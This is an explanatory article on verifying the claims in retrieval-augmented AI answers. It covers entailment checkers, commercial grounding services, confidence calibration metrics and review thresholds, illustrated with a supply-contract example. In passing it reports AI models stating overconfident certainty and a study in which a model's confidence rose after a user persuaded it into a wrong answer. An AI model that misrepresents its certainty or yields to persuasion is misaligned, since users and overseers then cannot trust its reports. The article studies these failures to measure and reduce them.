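Exact text matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. It suits text that should be identical in both places, such as quotations and links, and EvidenT uses it for these. It is much worse at judging meaning. Suppose A reads "The supplier shall waive the exit charge after three missed deliveries in a row". The false claim "The charge is waived after two missed deliveries" has eight words, and five of them appear in that sentence. An accurate paraphrase, "Three failed shipments running cancel the termination fee", also has eight words but shares only two. Any threshold low enough to accept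 the paraphrase would also accept the false claim. Matching also can't distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence, because it detects only that words are missing.

A small entailment model compares the meanings of the passage and the claim and returns a score. MiniCheck's best model has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and treats a score above 0.5 as support. Most checkers of this kind return scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect, but the scores are not necessarily reliable as probabilities.

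MiniCheck focused on training data, because existing examples rarely required a model to check several facts across several sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document that included all the pairs and supported the claim. Removing one of these sentences produced a similar document that usually no longer supported the claim, which GPT-4 then checked. MiniCheck also created examples by removing one sentence at a time from real documents. About 14,000 of these examples, with 21,000 from an existing collection, were enough to train the best model.

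An example from the paper shows why this training is useful. According to a summary of an interview, some airlines argue that they cannot control the weather or labour problems, but experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The interview therefore does not support the summary, although the summary uses the right words and is mostly accurate. A checker has to combine several remarks to find the error.

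MiniCheck performed about as well as GPT-4 in its developers' tests. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices. The price difference matters when checking many answers, because a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. It hardly matters for the supply contract, since GPT-4 cost less than a cent per claim and a mistake about the exit charge could cost far more.

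A small checker gives no reason for its verdict, so the manager would learn that the waiver claim failed but not that A requires three missed deliveries. MiniCheck's training data was only in English, and its tests did not require combining evidence from separate documents. In the more recent *Grounding Probes* (2026), a separate model reads the question, evidence and answer once, and a simple classifier estimates from that model's internal values whether the answer lacks support.

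A large general model can check claims without special training. It receives the claim, the evidence and a rubric with written rules for each verdict. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a rubric with four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only "supported" counts in a claim's favour. In that study the model also received a reference answer, which a company would not have for a new question. For the contract, a rubric could require the model to compare every number and condition, quote the clause it relied on and check for later amendments. The flag on the waiver could then include the reason.

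A large model may misjudge a claim because it relies on what it learned in training instead of the evidence, or it may reject claims too often. Akhter and colleagues' Qwen model labelled 24% of the parts of rumours false when fewer than 9% were, and most of its "false" verdicts were wrong. Microsoft, by contrast, has said that applications that just asked a general model whether an answer matched its source missed too many unsupported claims. Microsoft was promoting its own entailment model at the time, and general models have improved since.

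Large models sometimes do better than small ones. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 extracted claims by hand according to whether each followed from its original sentence. Labels from a prompted GPT-4o differed from theirs on five claims. Those from an older entailment model differed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. The sample is small and the entailment model was not MiniCheck, so the result mainly shows that a checker can do badly on text unlike its training data.

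### Combining the verdicts

The simplest answer score is the share of claims that passed. RAGAS, a method for evaluating RAG systems, calls this share "faithfulness", according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026):

> answer score = supported claims ÷ all claims

If the checker requires only one supporting document per claim, the assistant's claims about the notice period and exit charge pass, and its claim about the waiver fails. The answer scores 2/3, although only one of its three claims is safe to act on.

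The score also depends on how the system splits the answer. If it splits the claim about the exit charge into "Leaving early incurs a charge" and "The charge is 12% of remaining fees", three of four claims pass, and the score rises to 0.75 though the answer is unchanged. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting, because even a claim about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. Scores from two systems are therefore hard to compare unless both split answers the same way.

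Averages also hide rare errors. An answer with 19 supported claims and one false claim scores 0.95, even if the false claim is the waiver. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if all its parts are. A system could apply the same rule to whole answers, but it would then reject a good answer because of one mistaken verdict.

Mistaken verdicts may harm the combined result more than missing ones. Akhter and colleagues also tried a smaller graph-based model, which labelled the parts of rumours less accurately than Qwen (0.46 against 0.57) but left more parts unverified (35% against 16%). When each part had its own evidence, final judgements based on the two models' labels were about equally good, at 0.58 and 0.60. The group attributes this to the smaller model's tendency to leave parts unverified, which is plausible, but that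 model's results varied so much between runs that the evidence is weak.

### Google's check grounding service

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that covers all these steps except the search. The customer sends an answer and up to 200 source passages, which Google calls "facts", and the service returns results in less than half a second. It treats each sentence as one claim and marks sentences such as "Here is what I found" as not needing a check.

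A partly supported sentence counts as unsupported. Google's example is "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", which has the right founders but the wrong year. The service cites the supporting passages for claims that pass. Customers can set the citation threshold between 0 and 1, and the default is 0.6. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations.

The service also returns a support score for the whole answer, which "loosely approximates" the share of supported claims. In one example, the answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second claim gets no citation because Pitt was not in the film, even though Winslet was. One of the two claims is supported, which would be a share of 0.50, but the answer scores 0.54. Google does not explain the difference. Customers can also ask for a score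 for each claim.

Another example contains a wrong citation. The answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997" scores 0.99, but the citation for the release year points to a passage whose only date is April 1912, when the ship sank. The other passage gives the full release date. This may be a slip in the documentation rather than a real output, since the same page also names two different authors for the cited passage. The example still shows that a high support score does not guarantee a correct citation, because the score depends on whether any of the passages support the claim, not on whether the cited one does.

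Given the supply-contract answer with A and B as its facts, Google's service should cite A for the notice period and the exit charge, leave the waiver without a citation and return a score of around 0.67. The service has no documented "contradicted" verdict, so the manager would not learn that A contradicts the waiver or that B changes the notice period. The company could attach a date to each document, because the service accepts details such as author and title alongside the text, but Google does not promise that the later document would take priority.

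### Microsoft's and Amazon's checks

Microsoft and Amazon sell similar checks, but they return different results:

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Answer and sources | Answer and sources | Answer, sources and question |
| Unit of the result | Sentence, plus the whole answer | Unsupported stretches of text | Whole answer |
| Main output | Support score and citations | Yes or no, the share of unsupported text and the text itself | A grounding score and a relevance score |
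| Limit on sources | 200 passages of 10,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters |
| Limit on the answer | 4,096 tokens | 7,500 characters | 5,000 characters |

Only Google's service returns both a citation and a score for each supported claim, as Ceramic described. The limits on sources also matter for long documents, since a 60-page contract has 180,000 characters at about 3,000 a page. Google's service could take all of it in pieces, but a customer of the other two would have to select passages first and might leave out a relevant clause.

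Amazon's check, described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, scores an answer on whether it follows from the sources and on whether it addresses the question. In one example, a bank charges 23.99% for late credit card payments. If an answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge, AWS classes it as ungrounded but relevant, because the number belongs to a different fee. The customer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and can block answers that fall below it. The check combines all the sources before judging the answer, so it could in principle use A and B together, but the manager could not tell from a low score which of the three statements was wrong.

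AWS offers two versions of the check. The default, Classic, lowers the score for anything the sources do not state, including reasonable inferences. It could therefore mark down a claim about George Harrison's age worked out from two dates, though Rashkin and colleagues would count that claim as supported. The newer Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational answers, and gives more consistent scores when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The same answer can score differently in the two versions, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching.

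Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that flags unsupported text but does not cite sources for the rest. Customers can specify whether the content is medical or general, and whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. A faster mode returns only the result, while a slower one also explains it. The service supports only English, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still lists it as a preview.

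Microsoft's service can correctly flag an error but explain it wrongly. In a sample from Microsoft's *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, the Chinese edition of a guide for developers, a bank worker's pay is 10 an hour in the source but 12 in the answer. The service flags the answer, but its explanation describes the evidence as "neutral", as if the source did not mention her pay. A company that used these explanations to handle contradictions before missing evidence would give this error too low a priority.

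The slower mode and an optional correction feature both require the customer to connect its own GPT model. The correction feature rewrites unsupported text to match the sources. In Microsoft's example, it changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane. Given contract A, it could correct the waiver from two missed deliveries to three. But if the company supplied contract A without the amendment, the feature could change a correct answer of 60 days' notice to 90.

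## How confidence scores are produced and calibrated

A score of 0.9 beside a claim could be the estimated probability that the passage is relevant, that the source supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the whole answer is right. These can differ widely. Someone who had read both documents in the supply-contract example might judge the claim "Notice is 90 days" like this:

| What the number estimates | Probability | Reason |
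|---|---|---|
| The passage is relevant | 0.95 | The clause in A is about notice |
| The source supports the claim | 0.98 | The clause sets 90 days |
| The claim is true today | 0.02 | B cut the period to 60 days |
| The whole answer is right | 0.01 | The waiver is wrong as well |

A manager who mistook the 0.98 for the probability that the claim is true would allow a month too much for leaving. The label "confidence" does not prevent this mistake because it does not specify what the confidence is in.

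A true claim can also get a low support score. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It includes an estimate of failure rates that checked answers only against the three passages the search had returned, so sound clinical advice missing from those passages counted as unsupported. The model with the lowest rate of genuine hallucinations (0.97%) had the highest estimated failure rate (96%) because it wrote the longest answers.

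A score for a whole answer should usually be lower than the scores for its claims. If three claims each have a 0.9 chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

### Calibration and ranking

A company can test its scores by having people check a sample of claims. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the claims into groups with similar scores, often ten, and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims that were right:

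> ECE = sum over all groups of (claims in the group ÷ all claims) × |share right − average score|

Suppose people check 100 claims with these results:

| Score | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09. The lower scores are exactly right, and the higher ones are too high by 15 points.

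AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every right claim scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 69 right claims and 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong claim. The right claim scores higher in 720 pairs and lower in 360, and the two tie in 1,059. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 1,059 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,139, or about 0.58.

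If the system instead gave every claim a score of 0.69, the ECE would fall to 0, because 69% of the claims are right, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, so the manager would know how often the assistant is right, but they wouldn't help the manager decide which claims to check.

Some studies prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, and it uses no groups, whereas ECE can change with the number of groups. But the constant score of 0.69 does better here too, with a Brier score of 0.214 against 0.222 for the original scores, so a company should also look at AUROC.

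### Search scores and token probabilities

The cheapest scores are by-products of work that the system has already done. Many search systems convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *p*, and rank the passages by cosine similarity:

> similarity = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The result is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things. Word-matching search engines instead add up points for shared words, with no fixed maximum. Neither number is a probability, and both measure relevance at best. The clause in A would score very well for "Notice is 90 days", regardless of its age.

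In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute and Volkswagen used a technique called conformal prediction to try to give search scores a statistical meaning. They took questions whose source documents were known, collected the search scores of the correct passages, and set a threshold that about 90% of those scores exceeded. They then trusted any later passage that scored above the threshold. The technique guarantees that about 90% of correct passages will pass, provided that the new data resemble the old.

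That condition failed on financial documents. With ten passages per question, about 90% of questions should have had at least one trusted passage. Most of the 13 datasets came close, but two sets of financial questions reached only 76% and 61% because the search often missed the correct passage. On the weaker financial set, removing the untrusted passages then reduced the share of answers consistent with the reference from 65% to 50%, although it raised the share from 53% to 60% on a set of expert questions.

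Geissler and colleagues also describe the threshold as a 90% guarantee that a trusted passage comes from the right document, but that does not follow. If one passage in ten is correct, and 90% of the correct passages and half of the wrong ones exceed the threshold, only one trusted passage in six is correct.

Token probabilities are another by-product. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and a common score is their geometric mean:

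> score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose the model writes "Notice is 90 days" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.99. The score, their geometric mean, is 0.81, even though "90", the only word that matters, has a probability of just 0.5. A low score can be just as misleading, because the model may have split its probability between "90 days" and "three months", which mean much the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an answer's probability can even rise when a user persuades the model to give a wrong answer.

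Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. A company can then have an open model score the finished text. However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

A variant called P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The model reads its own answer and predicts whether it is true, and the score compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

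> P(True) = *p*("True") ÷ (*p*("True") + *p*("False"))

This takes one more short call. It still relies on the same model's knowledge, so if the model has seen only the old contract, nothing in that knowledge would lead it to mark 90 days as "False".

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that ignores differences in wording. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness. An entailment model or a general language model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is:

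> *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … )

Suppose the assistant answers "60 days" or "two months' time" seven times and "90 days" three times, and the grouping treats the first two as equivalent. The entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or 0.61 with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, it is 0. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less certain. The score in this example is 0.27.

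Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping by meaning, and 0.70 for P(True). The models, all now old, had no source documents in these tests.

For longer text, the group had a model split the answer into claims and write questions that each claim could answer. The original model answered each question three more times, and the score was the average entropy over the questions. This suits supervised generation, which already splits answers into claims, but it multiplies the number of model calls. Two later methods need less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from a model's internal values without repeated answers, and *Hallucination Detection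 on a Budget* (2025) uses a more efficient statistical estimate.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a British satellite television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. More seriously, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the search returns only contract A, the assistant will probably answer "90 days" all ten times, and the outdated claim will get the best possible score.

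Models often repeat the same wrong answer to hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, so agreement among its answers was a better guide to whether they were correct. An exploratory test of three Claude models found similar overconfidence. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so asking a second company's model is not a fully independent check.

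These were multiple-choice questions without documents, and looking up a notice period is much easier. Agreement may therefore be more reliable for a RAG assistant when the search finds the right documents, but it cannot show that the search missed one.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This adds only a few tokens to the answer and works with any model, including those that hide their token probabilities. However, the score is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

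Later training can make a model more overconfident. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, a common method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra material, such as the correct solution. This material makes the copy almost certain of its answers. The model learns to imitate both the answers and the certainty, but it will not have the solution when people use the model.

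The Salesforce group trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way on science questions. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, but its average stated confidence also rose, from 90% to 97%. The group then replaced the confidence in the training examples with the share of the model's own attempts that had been right. This brought average confidence down to 38%, about 12 points below accuracy, with one form of distillation, and left a gap of only 3 points with another. Training can therefore make stated confidence much more realistic, but only the model's developer, or a company that trains an open model itself, can do this.

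### Support scores and trained predictors

A checker's support score, such as those Google and Amazon return, estimates how well a source supports a claim, so a good checker should score the 90-day claim close to 1 against A. Producing the score takes little compute if the checker is a small model. When a general language model is the checker, the score is often just the model's stated confidence in its verdict and has the same weaknesses as any other stated confidence.

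A trained predictor combines several of these signals. The simplest is logistic regression:

> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

The inputs *x* could be the search similarity, the support score and the level of agreement, and the weights *b* are fitted to claims that people have already judged. The score estimates whatever those people judged. If they recorded whether each claim was true, not just supported, and one input showed whether a later amendment existed, the predictor could learn to lower the score of the 90-day claim. None of the signals can do this alone. Most of the work is in the labelling, because judging whether a claim is true takes longer than comparing it with one passage.

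Ding tried a simple combination on 50 science questions, averaging each answer's rank on three signals. The ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). The combination improved calibration but was no better than agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the sample is small.

Geissler and colleagues built a predictor from a model's attention values, which indicate how much each part of the input influences the next token. For each retrieved passage, they calculated the attention it received relative to all the input and output text, averaged over the answer. They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was consistent with a reference answer, as judged by GPT-3.5. The best AUROC on familiar types of data was 0.77. The share of inconsistent answers detected depends on the threshold and on how many false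 alarms the company accepts, so the paper's abstract is wrong to present this AUROC as a 77% chance of detecting them.

Performance dropped by up to 16% when the group trained the predictor on some datasets and tested it on others. A version that also used attention to the question and the system's instructions did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. The group still recommends the weaker version because the stronger one may have learned that certain kinds of question, such as financial ones, tend to get wrong answers. This pattern helps predict errors on similar data, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim matches its source.

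### Recalibrating scores

If the scores rank claims well but are too high, a company can correct them with labelled data. In the example with 100 claims, it could display 0.75 wherever the system returns 0.9. The ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0, while the AUROC would stay at 0.58 because the order of the claims would not change. The correction would be approximate, since with only 60 claims in the higher group, the 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

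Platt scaling does the same with a smooth curve:

> new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × old score + *b*))

A program chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labelled results as closely as possible. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, fitted them on the first 30% of each dataset. Temperature scaling, which is simpler, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

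*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* shows that recalibrating confidence scores does not always make them useful. On trivia questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.046 to 0.013, but the resulting AUROC was 0.495. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, much like giving every claim a score of 0.69. On questions about common misconceptions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 and left the AUROC at 0.794. Recalibration was worthwhile there because the scores were already good at ranking correct claims above incorrect ones.

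A correction also depends on the data used to fit it. Suppose the company amends many of its contracts, and its assistant keeps citing the old versions. Of the next 60 claims that the system scores at 0.9, perhaps only 30 are right. The corrected score should now be 0.5, but it would still be 0.75, and nothing in the system would reveal the error. New kinds of question can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues found that a predictor trained on a model's internal values did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. The company therefore needs to label fresh samples after such changes, including some answers from recently amended documents.

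Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, can also disrupt its confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this with six models of up to 14 billion parameters, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 scores based on token probabilities or agreement. After fine-tuning, the scores got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant).

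The study calls this calibration, but its main measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, evaluates how well the confidence scores rank answers. It measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are discarded. A value of 1 matches a perfect ordering, and 0 a random one. Platt scaling could not repair a loss in ranking quality, because it does not change the order of the answers.

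The near-even split between better and worse results is unreliable because the study may have counted high entropy as high confidence, when it actually means uncertainty. This error would explain why, on one set of questions, the result for token probability rose by 0.63 while the result for token entropy fell by 0.64. Similar pairs of opposite changes appear throughout the results. Many of the recorded losses may therefore be gains, and vice versa. The same problem may affect the study's conclusion that fine-tuning makes scores based on agreement underconfident.

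The changes are still large enough to justify testing scores again after fine-tuning. The study also found that token probabilities often rose when answer quality had not improved. One likely reason is that fine-tuning makes text similar to the training examples more probable, whether or not it is correct. A company that trains its assistant on old contracts could raise the probability the assistant assigns to the old terms.

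### How retrieved passages affect confidence

Retrieved passages can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from four datasets using three Wikipedia passages, and stated its confidence. The group retrieved the passages with two search methods. Averaged over the datasets, the ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, so stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by, on average, more than 40 percentage points. The average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, so the scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

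To find out why, the group gave two of the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two others. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, the ECE rose by about a third on average. The models tended to choose one answer and state about the same confidence as they did without the contradiction. Irrelevant passages, and related but unhelpful ones, made the models more confident on average, even though they added no evidence.

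Incomplete evidence can have a similar effect. *Not One Belief* cites a study of questions that require several facts. In that study, confirming one fact could increase the number of confident wrong answers until the model had the rest. The same could happen when an assistant finds an amendment to "the period in clause 9" but not clause 9 itself.

Liu and colleagues then tried to train the models to respond better. They wrote three rules: the model should rely on its own knowledge if passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from its own knowledge if no passage helps. For each training question, the model judged every passage, then the whole set, and then gave an answer and a confidence score. They kept about 2,000 examples in which the judgements were correct, the reasoning followed the rules, and the stated confidence was close to 100% for a right answer or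 0% for a wrong one. They fine-tuned each model on its own examples.

The table shows averages over the four models and four datasets, calculated from the group's results:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt with the three rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Full training, with judgements of the passages | 0.30 | 0.73 |

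Full training reduced the ECE by 10.9 points, from 0.405 to 0.296. This is about 27% of the original error, not the 10.9% given in the paper's abstract. The gain held with a different search method and with five passages instead of three, where the ECE fell by 8 points. Merely including the rules in the prompt reduced the ECE about half as much as full training, but made the ranking slightly worse. Training on the confidence numbers without the judgements brought almost no improvement on average, which suggests that the benefit came from assessing the passages.

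An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, and the rule for contradictions does not suit company documents. The assistant learned nothing about a private contract in training, and an amendment contradicts the original on purpose. The assistant should follow the later document, not lower its confidence in both or rely on its training. A company could use the same training method with a rule that favors later documents, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also tested only short answers, and another model wrote the passages they used for training and for the contradiction test.

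To measure uncertainty in RAG systems, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, converted questions from eight datasets into multiple choice and tested eight versions of RAG, most of them using Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied conformal prediction to the probabilities each system gave the options, forming a set that would contain the right answer about 90% of the time. The set needs only one or two options when a system is sure of its answers, and grows as the system becomes less certain.

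Retrieval usually improved accuracy and certainty together. On scientific claims, ordinary RAG raised accuracy from 45% to 70% and reduced the average set from 2.59 options to 1.94. On health claims, accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, but the average set barely changed, from 2.62 options to 2.65. On one of the two programming datasets, no version of RAG beat the 88% that the model reached without retrieval, while on the other the best version raised accuracy from 21% to 82%. No version did best in every field, so a company cannot assume scores that work on its technical manuals will also work on its contracts.

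Unlike the models in *NOVA*, most of the systems in *URAG* became less certain when ten irrelevant passages were added, though only on two of the three datasets, where accuracy also fell. The difference may come from how certainty was measured, because *URAG* used the probabilities of the answer options and *NOVA* used the model's stated confidence. If so, a model's probabilities may reflect a poor search even when its stated confidence does not.

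Nguyen and colleagues also gave the systems false information about their own confidence by swapping the favoured option's score with a lower one, without changing the passages or the question. Accuracy and certainty fell for most versions of RAG. A supervised generation system should therefore probably hide the assistant's stated confidence from the checker, which might otherwise give it more weight than the source.

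### Leading models in 2026

The best models are often overconfident too, though without the very large calibration errors in *NOVA*. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the closest test to a company's use. Sánchez built an artificial collection of financial documents with credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates. Six leading models answered 41 questions three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with the full collection. They searched the files themselves and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

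OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence score of about 98, but only 81% to 83% of those answers were right. The scores were also almost useless for ranking answers, because right and wrong answers got nearly the same score. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. For answers it scored at 90 or above, its confidence matched its accuracy with only the relevant documents and was 4.6 points too high with the full collection. But answers it scored between 80 and 89 were right only about 65% of the time.

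Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full collection had a stated confidence of at least 80. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, for example by failing to match "$8.4M" with "$8.4 million". Provisional corrections lowered the share to about 50%. The grader's mistakes probably also exaggerate GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 41 questions, but the difference between the two models is large.

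Calibration also varies widely between models in tests without documents. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found ECEs from 0.067 to 0.344. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than a system that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's newest models. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 12 leading models on science questions, most were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of only 0.027. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured ECEs of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and worse results for the other models.

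Size alone does not explain how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five models with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on medical questions. On one standard set, the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.815 and the largest 0.542. On specialist questions, most of the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers at close to chance level. The largest model's AUROC was 0.408, which means its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence scores than its right ones.

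Calibration depends heavily on task difficulty. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only about 10%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51. The selection exaggerates the error because it favours problems that the model had overrated. Unsolved mathematics is also very different from checking a contract, but the result shows that a model useful for hard work can still badly misjudge its chance of success.

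None of these tests of leading models repeats the most relevant experiment in *NOVA*, in which a correct passage and contradicting ones appear together. A company can run a small version by giving its assistant A alone, B alone and both together, and comparing the stated confidence. If the confidence in "90 days" stays the same when B is added, the score does not reflect the conflict between the documents.

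## How scores lead to flags, refusals and human review

A score makes no difference to the reader until the system has a rule for acting on it. Most rules compare the score with a threshold, but the system can do more than pass or block a claim:

| Action | In the supply-contract example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Show the claim with its citation | The 12% exit charge appears with a link to A | The source is outdated, or the checker was wrong |
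| Flag the claim | The waiver appears with a note that A contradicts it | The manager ignores the flag |
| Remove the claim | The waiver disappears | What remains is misleading |
| Search again | A new query looks for amendments to A | The search returns the same documents |
| Decline to answer | The assistant reports that it cannot confirm the notice period | The manager loses a useful answer |
| Send the claim to a person | A contracts lawyer checks the waiver | The lawyer trusts the score and skips the source |

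The checker's verdict should help decide what the system does next. If the checker found no evidence, another search may find some. If a source contradicts the claim, the system can show the manager the conflicting clause or pass the claim to someone who can interpret the clause.

Removing claims can do the most harm. Suppose the assistant correctly wrote that the charge is waived after three missed deliveries in a row, but the checker wrongly rejected this claim and it was removed. The manager would read only the true statement that leaving early costs 12% of remaining fees. A company whose supplier had just missed three deliveries might then pay a charge it did not owe. A flag would at least have shown the manager that there was a waiver to look into.

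### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of answers or claims that the system shows, and risk is the error rate among them:

> coverage = answers shown ÷ all answers
>
> risk = wrong answers shown ÷ answers shown

Take the earlier example of 100 claims that people had checked. Of the 60 claims scored 0.9, 45 were right, and of the 40 scored 0.6, 24 were right. The company can show everything or only the higher group:

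| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Right claims withheld | Wrong claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 25% | 24 | 16 |

The higher threshold lowers the risk by only six points and withholds more correct claims than wrong ones. Recalibrating the scores would not help, but a checker that ranked claims perfectly could show all 69 correct ones and no wrong ones.

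Where to put the threshold depends on what an error costs. If *p* is the probability that a claim is right, showing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. Sending it to a reviewer has a fixed cost and, in the simplest case, catches every error. The company should therefore show the claim without review if:

> *p* > 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs $30. A wrong phone number for the supplier might waste $50 of someone's time, so the threshold is 0.4. If $500,000 of fees remain on the contract, a manager who relies on the wrong waiver could cost the company $60,000, so the threshold is 0.9995. A single threshold for the whole assistant would be much too strict for phone numbers or much too lax for exit charges. A vendor's default, such as the 0.6 in Google's grounding service, cannot reflect these costs.

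The formula also needs a calibrated probability that the claim is true, which a support score does not provide.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A company could test its system on some questions and pick the threshold that gave an acceptable error rate. But a low rate in a small test may be luck. Dong and Shinnou allow for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026) by using the highest error rate that is plausible given the test results.

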